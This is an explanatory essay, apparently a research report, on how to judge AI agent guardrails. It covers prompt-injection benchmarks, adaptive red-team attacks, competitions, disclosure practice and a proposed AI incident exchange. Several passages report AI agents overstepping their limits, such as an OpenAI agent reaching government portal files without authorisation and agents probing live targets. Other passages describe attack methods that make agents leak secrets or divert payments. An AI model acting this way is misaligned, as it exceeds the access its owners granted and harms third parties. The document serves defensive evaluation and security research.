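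Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked and defended in 21 scenarios, with five contests per pairing in each scenario and 945 contests in all. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the defender's earlier answers, while the defender started afresh each time. Stopping after one round would have given attack success rates of 0% to 1%. After 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9% for Opus, 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and 16.8% for Gemini, and they were still rising.

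In a separate experiment on three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while those that had the same number of attempts but couldn't see the earlier ones won none. Learning from failed attempts evidently helped much more than having more attempts.

Jain and colleagues then replayed the inputs from 62 successful contests. The inputs worked again in 67% of trials against the model they had originally defeated, but in only 12% against the other two models. This is a serious problem for fixed lists of attacks, because testers usually collect them against particular models. A new agent may resist the attacks on a list mainly because they were written for another model.

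The rules for counting a success also matter. Jain and colleagues reported a range of 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds in the abstract on the ICML website, but 7.9% to 16.8% in the revised paper. Both versions describe 945 contests. The difference is small, but a developer who compared a new result with the wrong version could mistake it for progress.

### Small samples

Agent Memory Guard checks what an agent writes to and reads from its long-term memory, because text planted there could affect later sessions. It is OWASP's reference implementation for defending against memory poisoning, one of the ten risks on its list for agents, so developers may well regard it as the recommended solution. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* reports that it caught 37 of 40 attacks (92.5% recall) and raised no false alarms in 15 harmless cases.

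Another 40 attacks of the same kind might well give a different result. A 95% confidence interval indicates how far the true recall could plausibly be from the measured one. For a measured share p in n cases, the Wilson method, which suits small samples, gives

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

The guard caught 37 of 40 attacks, or 92.5%. The confidence interval for that rate runs from about 80% to 97%, so the guard could plausibly miss between 3% and 20% of such attacks.

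The result for false alarms is even less certain. If the true false positive rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 15 harmless cases is (1 − f)¹⁵. A guard that wrongly flagged 18% of harmless cases would therefore still get a perfect result in about one in 20 tests of this size. If an agent saved 1,000 harmless notes a year, its owner could face anywhere from zero to about 180 false alarms.

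The guard would need to handle 299 harmless cases without a false alarm to show with the same confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 1%, and almost 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. The larger test is reasonable because a detector may need a rate that low when attacks are rare.

Scores for individual types of attack can rest on very few cases. Agent Memory Guard had 80% recall on abnormally large entries and missed only one, which implies that there were five cases. With four out of five detected, the 95% confidence interval for recall is 38% to 96%.

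These intervals cover only the effect of chance. The project picked its 40 attacks by hand, and real attackers may choose differently. The guard missed two access tokens because they were slightly too long to match its rules, and it may miss more as providers change their formats. Its rules are also public, and the current score doesn't include attacks designed with knowledge of them, though the project plans to test some.

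A large number of cases can also be less informative than it looks. AutoDojo's 389 AgentDojo cases combine 57 user tasks with only 21 attack goals, so one weakness can cause many failures. Jain and colleagues accounted for similar repetition in their replay experiment, where 186 trials came from only 62 saved contests. Their interval for the 67% success rate runs from 58% to 76%, wider than the 60% to 74% that would have resulted from treating all the trials as independent.

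Small samples are still useful for finding questions to test properly. In one of Jain and colleagues' scenarios, Opus revealed a secret in 9 of 15 contests, while GPT-5.4 did so in 1 of 15. When the researchers reran the scenario with 60 contests for each model, Opus revealed the secret in 30 and GPT-5.4 in 6. The two models' overall scores were too close to tell apart, so an owner who looked only at the average would have missed this large, repeatable difference.

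A defence's average result can hide the same kind of difference. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the models to trust the original task over later additions that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 of 270 to 70 of 270. They fell to zero in two scenarios but stayed at 18 of 45 in the one about the secret, so the added paragraph would not have helped an owner mainly worried about a stolen password.

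### Developers who test their own product

When developers benchmark their own product, they choose the cases, the categories and the rival products, and each choice can favour their product even if they are trying to be fair. They still have reason to run the first test, because they know the product best and nobody else may be willing to pay for one.

SingGuard-NSFA is a family of four open guardrail models for agents. According to Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA*, all four scored an F1 above 94% on three test sets in the project's own benchmarks, several points ahead of competing guardrails of similar size. But an owner can't work out from F1 alone how many false alarms to expect. In a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless cases, a guardrail could reach an F1 of 94% with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 1.5%, or with 99% recall and a false positive rate of nearly 12%.

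The developers also defined the 185 kinds of risk that SingGuard-NSFA covers. A rival guardrail trained on other categories may do badly on their tests even if it is no worse for its own purpose. One of their experiments suggests this effect could be large. Attaching small add-ons trained for their risk categories to Llama Guard 3 raised its F1 by 17.6 points on one of the test sets. Help Net Security gives only the project's own figures, so an owner who wanted independent confirmation would need a test by someone else, on cases the developers hadn't chosen.

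A conflict of interest doesn't make a result false, and some results count against the people who publish them. Chaowei Xiao and Ning Zhang, who co-wrote *AutoDojo*, also helped develop PIGuard, so they had little reason to exaggerate PIGuard's 28% failure rate. Several of the paper's co-authors also developed ROPE, which did well in the test. An independent repeat would therefore add more confidence in ROPE's result than in PIGuard's.

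The *AgentShield Benchmark* is meant to make self-run tests checkable. It ranks seven products on 537 cases in eight categories, and AgentGuard comes first with 98.4 points out of 100. The benchmark's maintainer, posting on the forum Hacker News as doronp, disclosed that he also runs AgentGuard. He said AgentGuard was tested through a separate route with signed results instead of the standard open one.

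The signed route is meant for vendors that don't want to reveal how their product works. The vendor first submits a hash of its model, a short fingerprint that would change if the model did. An authority then reveals a random number that determines which cases the vendor must run. The vendor runs them on its own computers and submits signed results, which others can check for later changes.

This should stop a vendor from swapping the model after seeing the selection, reporting only its best cases, or editing the results. It can't stop a vendor from tuning the model to the public test cases before submitting the fingerprint. It also offers little protection if the vendor and the authority are the same person, so someone independent would need to supply the random number and check the package. Outsiders who can't run AgentGuard still can't test it on their own cases.

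AgentShield publishes its scoring formula, so readers can see which choices shaped the ranking. It subtracts 40 × (false positive rate)^1.3 points for blocking legitimate requests. Deepset, the detector that flagged over half of the harmless prompts in Mozilla.ai's test, wrongly blocked 37% of AgentShield's legitimate requests. It lost 11 points for this and still came second. An owner who must handle every false alarm might want a much larger penalty. AgentGuard blocked none of the 65 legitimate requests, which is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to 4.5%.

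Doronp has published the cases and the scoring code and invites others to rerun the tests. HOL, which develops a guardrail, goes further in *Guard Research* by offering outside reviewers a package for repeating its tests and small grants for doing so, under rules that don't depend on the outcome. It says it won't claim an independent result until an outside reviewer has taken part. Paying reviewers makes them somewhat dependent on the developer, but it also addresses the free-rider problem that makes replications rare.

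### Training on the test

A guardrail can also score well because its developer trained it on the test cases, or on close copies of them. This is called contamination, and it can happen by accident because developers share and recombine public datasets. For example, one of SingGuard-NSFA's test sets adapts cases from the public benchmarks AgentDojo, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. A reader would need to know how SingGuard-NSFA's developers kept the training and test data apart, although the reuse isn't evidence that they trained on those cases.

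The best way to detect contamination is to write new cases of the same kind and difficulty and compare the scores. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI did this for a popular benchmark of school arithmetic. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models showed little or no drop. Contamination can therefore distort a ranking by inflating only some products' scores.

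A guardrail can have much the same weakness without having seen any test cases if its training attacks all follow a few patterns. He and colleagues trained one version of their defence only on fixed attacks. Other fixed attacks still succeeded 26.0% of the time, and an adaptive attack succeeded 50.0% of the time. When they trained it on a varied set of generated attacks, these rates fell to 4.2% and 17.5%. Their full method, which also trains the model to check its actions against the user's task, reduced them to 2.9% and 7.5%. The last figure is 3 cases out of 40, and the researchers were testing their own defence.

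He and colleagues did keep their training and test tasks separate, training on shopping, software and daily-life tasks from another benchmark, AgentDyn, and testing on AgentDojo. Jain and colleagues used a similar separation in a public competition. Participants developed their attackers and defenders on ten scenarios, and the organisers scored them on 21 others. Unseen test cases lose their value once the organisers publish them, so someone has to keep writing new ones.

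### The same guardrail in a different setting

Even a large, independent test with fresh cases shows how a guardrail performs only under the conditions of the test. One common change in conditions is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the agent looks up documents and adds them to the user's request. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether adding harmless documents affects a guardrail's verdict. Five models acting as guardrails judged 6,795 harmful requests, each with and without five related Wikipedia passages.

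The request was equally harmful in both versions, so the verdict should have stayed the same. On average, it changed in 10.9% of cases, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict in 24% of cases, and about 90% of those changes were from right to wrong. Passages that contained no attack therefore raised its miss rate by about 19 percentage points.

Guardrails that checked an agent's answers changed their verdicts in 8.4% of cases when documents were added to their context. The researchers reviewed 150 of these changes by hand and judged 64% to be for the worse. Adding a single document was enough to cause most of the instability. Telling the guardrail to take the added context into account or letting it reason for longer helped only slightly. The tests used chatbot-style requests, so the exact rates may not apply to payments, but a bill-paying assistant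 also regularly adds invoices and emails to its context.

The tasks can matter as much as the documents. Progent limits an agent's tool calls to those the user's request seems to need. On AgentDojo, it lowered ordinary task completion by at most 7 percentage points. On AgentDyn, whose tasks are more open-ended, agents using two different models completed 46.7% and 36.7% of ordinary tasks without a defence, but fewer than 7% with Progent. A developer who had read only the AgentDojo result could install a guardrail that stops the agent from completing most open-ended tasks.

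Two careful studies can disagree about the same guardrail on the same benchmark. Ma and colleagues found that PIGuard made every model they tested complete far fewer ordinary tasks, while He and colleagues found hardly any loss. In the second study, task completion with PIGuard rose from 61.9% to 63.9% on one model and fell from 48.5% to 45.4% on the other. The studies used different models, and only He and colleagues included AgentDojo's Workspace tasks. The studies may also have connected PIGuard to the agent in different ways. Ma and colleagues deleted each sentence PIGuard flagged, which can remove information the agent needs, such as the amount of a bill it has to pay.

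### Why keep static tests?

Static benchmarks still have value, partly because they are much cheaper to run. One of He and colleagues' adaptive attacks could run the agent up to 200 times per case, so testing all 420 cases could take 84,000 runs for each combination of guardrail and model, compared with 420 for a single fixed attack. The researchers used only 40 cases because of this cost, and volunteers maintaining a free guardrail can afford far less testing.

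Static tests are also easier to repeat and compare, because every guardrail faces the same attacks. The result of an adaptive test depends partly on the attacker. In *AutoDojo*, the attack success rate against PIGuard varied from 24.9% to 28.0% depending on which language model wrote the attacks, and it rose from 26.0% after two rounds to 30.8% after twelve. The best earlier adaptive method reached only 18.1% with the same budget. An adaptive success rate is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

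Adaptive attacks can succeed less often than fixed ones. This happened in a few of Ma and colleagues' comparisons, mostly with weak defences, because the researchers required the text of each adaptive attack to differ from every attack they started with. A real attacker could use whichever attack worked best, so testers should report both success rates.

Static tests are especially good at catching regressions, meaning things that used to work and have stopped working. If a new version of a guardrail misses 30 attacks that the old version blocked, its developers can find out within hours and examine those 30. Adaptive testing can supply new cases for these tests. Ma and colleagues have released a library of the attacks they generated, which developers can run as a fixed test. Successful attacks worked again in only two-thirds of replays on the same model, so developers should run each case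 several times before concluding that anything has changed.

A failed static test is also stronger evidence than a passed one. A guardrail that misses widely known attacks is clearly weak, but if it blocks them all, the sensible next step is to test it against an attacker who adapts. *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a draft that China Mobile staff submitted to the IETF, similarly lists static evaluation alongside dynamic evaluation and tests that set attackers against defenders.

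### What to publish with a score

A score can support a recommendation only if others can repeat the test and an owner can tell whether it applies to their agent. The people publishing it should therefore include:

- the version and settings of the guardrail, the agent's model and tools, and the version of the benchmark
- the number of attacks and harmless cases, with the errors on each and a confidence interval
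- the results for the same agent without the guardrail, including how many ordinary tasks it completed
- whether the attacker could adapt, what the attacker knew, and how many attempts were allowed
- who ran and paid for the test, and whether they have a stake in any of the products
- where the training data came from, and how the developers kept it separate from the test
- the result of every case, so that others can apply their own costs for missed attacks and false alarms

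Agent Memory Guard's developers could write that it caught 37 of 40 hand-picked attacks (95% interval 80% to 97%) and flagged none of 15 harmless cases, which is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 18%. They could add that they ran the test themselves, that no attacker adapted to the guard's rules, and that the test didn't include a working agent. This sounds less impressive than "92.5% recall and 100% precision", but OWASP's members could use it to decide what to test next, and a developer could see why the guard shouldn't be an agent's only protection.

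## What do published red-team results and incident reports add?

Published red-team results and incident reports can reveal problems that no benchmark designer thought of. A benchmark estimates how often a guardrail fails on a set of cases, while a red team tests whether attackers can make it fail, and an incident report describes a failure that affected real systems. Neither red-team results nor incident reports give a reliable failure rate for ordinary use, because red teams look for the weakest point and companies may not disclose incidents.

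### What a successful attack proves, and what a failed one doesn't

A single payment to an unapproved account refutes the claim that a policy engine never sends one, even if the engine has blocked thousands of others. It hardly matters who found the failure, as long as other people can reproduce it. For example, anyone can start Microsoft's toolkit without rules and reproduce the problem Periculo raised.

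A single failure is weaker evidence against a claim about a rate. A guardrail that blocks 95% of attacks will still let some through, so a critic would need a fair sample of attacks to show that the true rate is lower.

The failure also has to be reproducible, which is harder to establish when a language model can respond differently to the same input. A tester should therefore repeat a successful attack and state how many repeats succeeded. Linux kernel maintainers require every security report to include a reproducer, which lets them trigger the fault themselves. If the reproducer doesn't work, they seriously question whether the fault exists, according to Help Net Security's *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (2026).

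When an attack fails, the result is only as informative as the attackers were skilled, well informed and well resourced. Let w be the owner's estimate, before the test, of the chance that the guardrail has a serious weakness. Let d be the chance that the testers would find the weakness if it existed. If they find nothing,

chance that the weakness exists = w × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − w × d).

Suppose the owner thinks there is a 50% chance that the guardrail has a weakness, and a red team truthfully reports "no successful attacks". If the team were beginners with a free afternoon, they might have had a 10% chance of finding a weakness that was there, so their report lowers the owner's estimate only to 47%. If they were experts who had read the code and spent a month on it, they might have had a 90% chance, and the same report lowers the estimate to 9%.

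Developers can estimate d by planting flaws in a copy of the guardrail and counting how many the testers find. If the testers find six out of ten, d is about 60%, and finding no real weakness would lower the owner's estimate to 29%. Real weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones, so 29% is probably too low.

Developers who test their own defences may not be the strongest attackers available. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; listed in the USENIX Security 2026 programme) reports that most of the 12 published defences it examined failed under determined testing. Its 14 authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and few volunteer projects could assemble such a team. The result shows that a defence can pass its developers' own tests, appear in a research paper and still have a serious weakness. Because the researchers chose which 12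 defences to attack, it doesn't show that most guardrails would fail in the same way.

### How public competitions work

A competition can recruit many more attackers than a project could hire. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran one targeting AI agents with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Under the rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, participants attacked anonymous models and each week received new harmful behaviours to try to trigger. Experts from the British institute and its American counterpart judged the results.

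Thousands of people took part, and 161 of them shared $171,800 in prizes. Gray Swan rewarded people for finding many successful attacks, for being the first to make a particular model misbehave in a particular way, and for a first success by a newcomer. It also rewarded reports of models refusing harmless requests.

Participants submitted 1.8 million attacks against 22 agents in 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000 of them (about 3.3%) succeeded. At that rate, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have a 49% chance of at least one success. But the owner of the bill-paying assistant can't use this rate to predict how often attacks on it would succeed, because the total includes attempts by both beginners and experts, and people who find an attack that works have a reason to submit variations of it.

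A more recent competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, dealt only with planted text. Attackers tried to make agents do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, deleting files or sending money. Gray Swan's *Latest News* reported in March 2026 that 464 participants had made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. Every model failed at least once. NIST, whose AI centre CAISI helped analyse the data, sees such contests as a better way to measure how well defences will hold up against real adversaries.

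The organisers turned the results into a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks covering 41 harmful behaviours. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that they took up to nine attacks for each combination of model and behaviour, with an average of seven. But thirteen models and 41 behaviours make 533 combinations, which would average only five attacks each. The published average therefore presumably leaves out the combinations without a successful attack, of which there would be about 120 to 175. So although every model failed, there were probably many harms that participants couldn't get a particular model to commit.

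The organisers released different parts of the data to different groups. Anyone can download the testing software, which doesn't include the texts of the attacks, and a selection of the attacks on open-weight models. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and the British and American government institutes received everything. Volunteers who maintain a guardrail may need the data more than the large companies do, but they have access to less of it. They can use the public selection, write their own attacks, or ask the organisers to run the full benchmark for them.

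OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped pay for the prizes in 2025, and they have an interest in how models like theirs perform. Anonymous models and government judges made it harder for sponsors to influence verdicts. Sponsors could still influence which systems and harms a contest covers, so the organisers should say who made those choices.

These contests compare the models behind agents, so their results don't show which open-source guardrail an owner should install. The same format could show this if participants attacked the same agent with each of several guardrails in turn, and once with none. Gray Swan, which had run six rounds of the Arena by August 2026, has since moved a little closer to this. In November, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a new three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model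 to its tools. Reflection, which is entering its Beam model and co-sponsoring the contest, calls it the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far.

### What a usable report states

Readers can't judge a red-team result without knowing what the attackers had to work with. The table lists what testers might publish about an imaginary guardrail for the bill-paying assistant and the mistake each item helps readers avoid.

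| Item | Example | Mistake it helps to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Release 2.3.1 in strict mode, with the agent's model and tools named | Applying the result to a release with different faults |
| Attacker's knowledge | Testers had read the code but didn't know which accounts the owner had approved | Treating a test by uninformed attackers as a test by informed ones |
| Attacker's budget | Two experienced testers, ten days, $3,000 for computing | Assuming that a month of work would have found nothing more |
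| Number of attempts | 14 of 400 attempts succeeded, and the best attack worked in 7 of 10 repeats | Mistaking a rare accident for a dependable attack, or the reverse |
| Definition of success | Money reached an account the owner hadn't approved | Counting a strange reply as a stolen payment |
| Cost to ordinary use | The agent paid 91 of 100 genuine bills, compared with 96 without the guardrail | Choosing a guardrail that is safe because it blocks everything |
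| Funding | The developer paid, but the testers could publish whatever they found | Overlooking a reason to test gently or leave out bad news |
| Disclosure | Testers told the maintainers on 3 June, a fix came out on 20 June, and the report followed on 1 July | Assuming that a fault is still open, or that a fix exists |

A report can be useless if it doesn't say exactly which version it covers. The Linux maintainers won't process a report that names only the "latest mainline" version, because that version keeps changing. They need an exact release or the identifier of a particular change to the code.

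When testers find no way past a safeguard, the result is much stronger evidence if they know how the system works internally than if they can only send messages to the finished product. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes unusually well-informed testers. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire examine some of its internal systems. Depending on the evaluation, they may receive unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and they can question the engineers responsible. But OpenAI decides what access each evaluation needs, and Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish findings.

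Testers of an open-source guardrail can read its code without negotiating an agreement. They are more likely to lack time and money than access, so the budget may be the most revealing item in their reports.

### Should the details be public?

Researchers who favour full publication argue that nobody can verify a result from a summary. With the details, others can repeat the attack, maintainers of similar guardrails can look for the same fault, and users can decide whether to switch. Publication also makes it harder for a developer to ignore the problem.

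The main argument against publishing is that attackers read the same reports. They can use an attack on the day it appears, while users may take weeks to install a fix, and casual users may never install one. A maintainer can't recall copies of a guardrail that people have already downloaded.

A principle from cryptography helps with part of this dispute. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learned how it worked. Only the key should need to be secret, because users can easily replace it. The design of AES, for example, is public, and its security depends on the key.

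The principle works well for some guardrails. If a policy engine allows payments only to approved accounts, an attacker who has read the rule still can't add an account to the list. The owner's password for approving accounts works much like a key, and the owner can change it if someone steals it. Knowing how a sandbox works also shouldn't help a program escape it. If publishing the design of such a guardrail makes it unsafe, the design was faulty.

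A detector usually has no secret key, and anyone can download all the rules or parameters that determine its verdict, so attackers can check in private whether it would flag a particular message. This weakness affects both Agent Memory Guard's readable rules and open-weight classifiers, which attackers can run themselves.

Keeping a detector secret offers some protection because attackers have to try their messages on a working agent, whose operator may notice and cut off their access. But the attacker in *AutoDojo* often got past PIGuard on one model without being told which defence it faced. Secrecy also prevents independent researchers from examining the detector, so its developers may learn of a weakness only after attackers are already using it. For an open-source project, it is more realistic to assume that attackers have a copy and to put a policy engine or spending limit behind the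 detector.

Kerckhoffs's principle is about publishing a design, so it doesn't settle whether testers should publish working attacks. When Jain and colleagues replayed attacks on other models, the attacks seldom worked. This suggests that publishing an attack is most dangerous for people who still use the affected version, which is a good reason to wait until they have had a chance to update.

### Coordinated disclosure as a compromise

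Security researchers usually report faults through coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a fault tells the maintainers privately and agrees with them on a publication date, often up to 90 days later. Once the maintainers have a fix available, both sides publish what they know, often with a public identifier that lets users check whether their version has the fault. If the maintainers do nothing, the finder can publish anyway when the deadline passes.

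The length of the delay should depend on how soon someone else is likely to find the same fault. If the chance of that is 1% each day, it reaches about 60% over 90 days. If the daily chance is 20%, it reaches 89% in ten days, and a long delay mainly keeps users uninformed.

AI tools have made it more common for researchers to find the same bug independently. The Linux security team often receives reports of the same AI-found bug from different researchers on the same day. Help Net Security reports that the maintainers discuss and fix these bugs in public because secrecy "would protect nobody". The public description still omits how to exploit the bug, and the reporter sends the reproducer to the maintainers privately. For other bugs, they reserve the private security list for urgent faults that are easy to exploit and threaten many users, but they encourage anyone who is unsure to report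 privately.

A guardrail project could adopt similar rules for faults in its code. For example, if a policy engine misreads account numbers of a certain length, the maintainers can fix the code and announce which releases are affected. The fix may reveal the fault to attackers, so users need to install it quickly.

Coordinated disclosure is less suitable when an agent or classifier fails without an identifiable error in its code. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that such failures often have no fix or vulnerability identifier to publish. The maintainers of a classifier may have to retrain it, and the new version may catch the reported attack but miss a slightly different one. The same weakness may affect ten other guardrails, so whoever finds it has to decide whom to tell.

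In these cases, testers could tell every maintainer they can identify, publish the success rate and test conditions, and withhold the attack for longer. Maintainers can use the attack privately in the meantime. Microsoft's open-source tool RAMPART turns red-team findings and real incidents into tests that run whenever the software changes, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. A fault found once then becomes part of a static benchmark.

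### A proposed exchange for AI incidents

Red-teamers set out to find faults and usually want credit for finding them, but a company whose agent has just broken into someone else's system has much less reason to come forward. On 4 August 2026, the Linux Foundation published a proposal to address this, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance drafted it and modeled it on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which pilots and others in aviation use to report mistakes and near misses in confidence.

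*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and sets out seven choices that designers of such a system face. They must decide its purpose, who reports to whom, what kinds of incident count, whether harm must already have happened, whether anyone enforces reporting, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens to a report afterwards. The SAFE draft deals with most of these choices.

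Its purpose is shared learning, without blame or enforcement. AI developers, companies that use agents, cloud and tool providers, and independent researchers could all take part, and government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers". According to Axios, members would agree to report when an AI system:

- gains access to another organisation's system, or exploits it, without authorisation
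- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that this is unauthorised

Members would also report certain near misses. Krell expects these to be the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes accounts of agents that tested a boundary and failed to cross it. A company would have to report an incident even if it had believed the agent was in a simulation. It would also have to keep evidence such as prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials, which Justin Boitano of NVIDIA compares to flight recorder data.

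The draft has a deadline for each step:

- Members notify affected organisations as soon as possible.
- They notify customers within 72 hours of a credible exposure of data, as Cybersecurity Dive reports.
- They send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
- They publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, subject to security, legal and investigative constraints.
- They provide an update on repairs within 90 days.

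SAFE would look for failures that recur across the reports and recommend ways to prevent them. It might also publish tests, detection rules, recommended settings and policies that software can apply directly. These could help people who never see the confidential reports. For instance, the maintainers of a free guardrail could add the tests to their own test suite and fix a weakness before it affected their users.

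A breach in Australia shows what difference the deadlines might make. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on a government portal for health statistics. OpenAI identified the breach in August but didn't notify the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. Even if OpenAI had identified the breach on 31 August, a SAFE member in its position would have owed the exchange a report by 4 September. If the deadlines ran only from discovery, though, they would not have shortened the weeks OpenAI took to notice the breach.

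SAFE wouldn't have applied in any case, because OpenAI hadn't joined the Alliance. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, acknowledged that the company should have acted much faster. He supports reporting rules similar to those for software vulnerabilities, but points out that some governments want a thorough analysis first while others want to be notified immediately.

### Objections to SAFE

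The most serious objection is that companies could be punished for taking part. The draft offers no safe harbour (legal protection for those who report), and regulators and affected parties keep all their legal rights. *Flight Recorders Without Immunity*, from the technology company TinyFish's newsletter, argues that an opposing lawyer can demand the logs a member preserves for SAFE in a lawsuit. The risk became easier to imagine in November, when California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general said that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

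NVIDIA's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. Security firms already exchange information about attacks, but mostly about what outsiders did to them. Under SAFE, companies would report harm their own agents did to others, for which they might be liable.

Pilots have more protection when they report their own mistakes. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes reporting himself after he misheard an air traffic controller and briefly entered restricted airspace. Because he reported promptly, he received limited immunity for an inadvertent violation. A similar waiver might encourage AI companies to report near misses, but the aviation waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes, so an AI version would probably exclude many of the break-ins that SAFE is supposed to collect.

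Accascina is more concerned about who runs the exchange. NASA can't punish pilots and sells them nothing, while SAFE would depend on the organisations that take part. The draft includes no public body like NASA. The Linux Foundation promises that no single vendor would control the findings, but vendors could still share an interest in defining incidents narrowly. Accascina recommends that public-interest institutions help define incidents and design tests, without seeing confidential reports or having a veto.

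He also objects to letting a company decide whether publishing its own failure would be safe, since embarrassment could easily pass for a security concern. He suggests keeping individual reports confidential but publishing the lessons, with narrow, time-limited exceptions that someone other than the company can review. This resembles coordinated disclosure, where maintainers can ask for a delay but can't block publication indefinitely.

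TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines* argues that the draft's nine categories of evidence will determine which incidents the exchange recognises, because an event that leaves none of this evidence may never count as an incident. Small projects and home users are the least likely to keep detailed records, so a system that relies on them would mostly collect the failures of large organisations.

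The draft's three kinds of reportable incident might also leave out a diverted payment. An assistant that pays a false invoice uses access its owner gave it, doesn't break into another organisation's system, and may not reveal anything confidential. The draft fits agents that escape their limits better than it fits guardrails fooled by planted text, although home users are more likely to face the second problem.

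The exchange may also be mixing incident reporting with information sharing. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry group, distinguishes the two, describing information sharing as a continual exchange of findings before anything has gone wrong. Such sharing depends heavily on trust, and the Forum warns that confusing it with incident reporting could produce systems that are hard to enforce or that discourage cooperation. SAFE sets fixed deadlines, as a reporting system does, but relies on its participants' goodwill.

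A reader of Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores, asked what SAFE could offer when only the AI companies can see what their agents have done. Air traffic controllers, by contrast, can see a plane stray off course even if the pilot doesn't report it. Accascina replied that SAFE would offer "a common system of record, rather than no system at all." SAFE was still a proposal in early December 2026, as the Alliance had apparently announced neither a final version nor a date for accepting the first reports.

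## Do stars, downloads, badges and scans tell users what is safe?

Few people who install a guardrail will read a red-team report on it. They are more likely to see a star count, a download count, a badge or a clean scan result. Each of these signals helps only if good guardrails are more likely to have it than bad ones:

odds that a guardrail is good, given the signal = odds before × (share of good guardrails with the signal ÷ share of bad guardrails with it).

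Suppose the owner of the bill-paying assistant thinks a guardrail is as likely to be good as bad. If 60% of good guardrails and 40% of bad ones have more than 1,000 stars, seeing that many stars raises the chance that this one is good from 50% to only 60%. If 60% of good guardrails and 6% of bad ones have passed a demanding outside test, a pass raises the chance to 91%. The more easily the developer of a bad guardrail can buy or fake a signal, the closer the percentages for good and bad guardrails get, and if they are equal, the signal doesn't change the chance at all.

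### What a star records

GitHub users star a project to show appreciation or to bookmark it, so a star doesn't show that anyone has run or read the code.

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched GitHub's public records from July 2019 to December 2024 for stars that people had bought or traded. The study's tool looked for accounts that starred one project and did almost nothing else, and large groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects at about the same time. It found about 6 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 projects that had probably run a campaign to get them. In July 2024, the worst month, these projects made up 16.7% of all projects that gained at least 50 stars.

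The tool can make mistakes, but 90% of the projects with suspected fake-star campaigns had disappeared from GitHub by January 2025, compared with 5% of a random sample. Judging by their names, most of the missing projects posed as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and probably spread malware. One project that stole cryptocurrency had 111 stars, at least 109 of them suspected fakes. Among the projects with suspected campaigns that were still online, AI projects were the largest group after spam and phishing.

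Suspected fake stars made up no more than about 1% of all stars in any month, so they matter most for small, new projects. Sellers usually offer at least 50 stars at a time, which could make a guardrail with ten stars look established but would hardly change how one with 5,000 looks.

Buying stars seems to be a poor way to build a lasting project. He and colleagues estimate that a 1% rise in a project's fake stars goes with a 0.07% rise in real ones the next month, about a fifth of the effect of real stars, and that the effect turns negative after two months. But a malicious project can harm users without lasting, and about 84% of the projects with fake-star campaigns were active for less than ten days.

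The researchers advise against relying on star counts alone for high-stakes decisions. Even genuine stars can mislead, because users can judge how convenient a guardrail is much more easily than how well it protects them.

### Badges and curated lists

The Open Source Security Foundation offers two signals that are more directly related to security. Its Scorecard tool automatically checks a project's public repository for practices such as reviewing changes, publishing a way to report vulnerabilities and fixing known ones. It scores each practice from 0 to 10 and calculates a weighted average, in which checks for the most serious risks count four times as much as checks for the least serious. Developers can't enter their own scores, but they can earn some points with little effort, for example by adding a policy file or approving their own changes from a second account.

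The foundation's Best Practices badge depends mostly on developers' own answers to a questionnaire with more than 60 criteria at the basic level. Software checks some of the answers, and all of them are public, so others can dispute them. But an attacker who had become a maintainer, as Jia Tan did at XZ Utils, could fill in the questionnaire.

Both signals describe how developers run a project, and neither involves testing a guardrail with an email that contains planted instructions. The adaptive attacks that beat PIGuard in 28% of AutoDojo's cases did not exploit a listed vulnerability in PIGuard's code, so they would not lower its Scorecard result.

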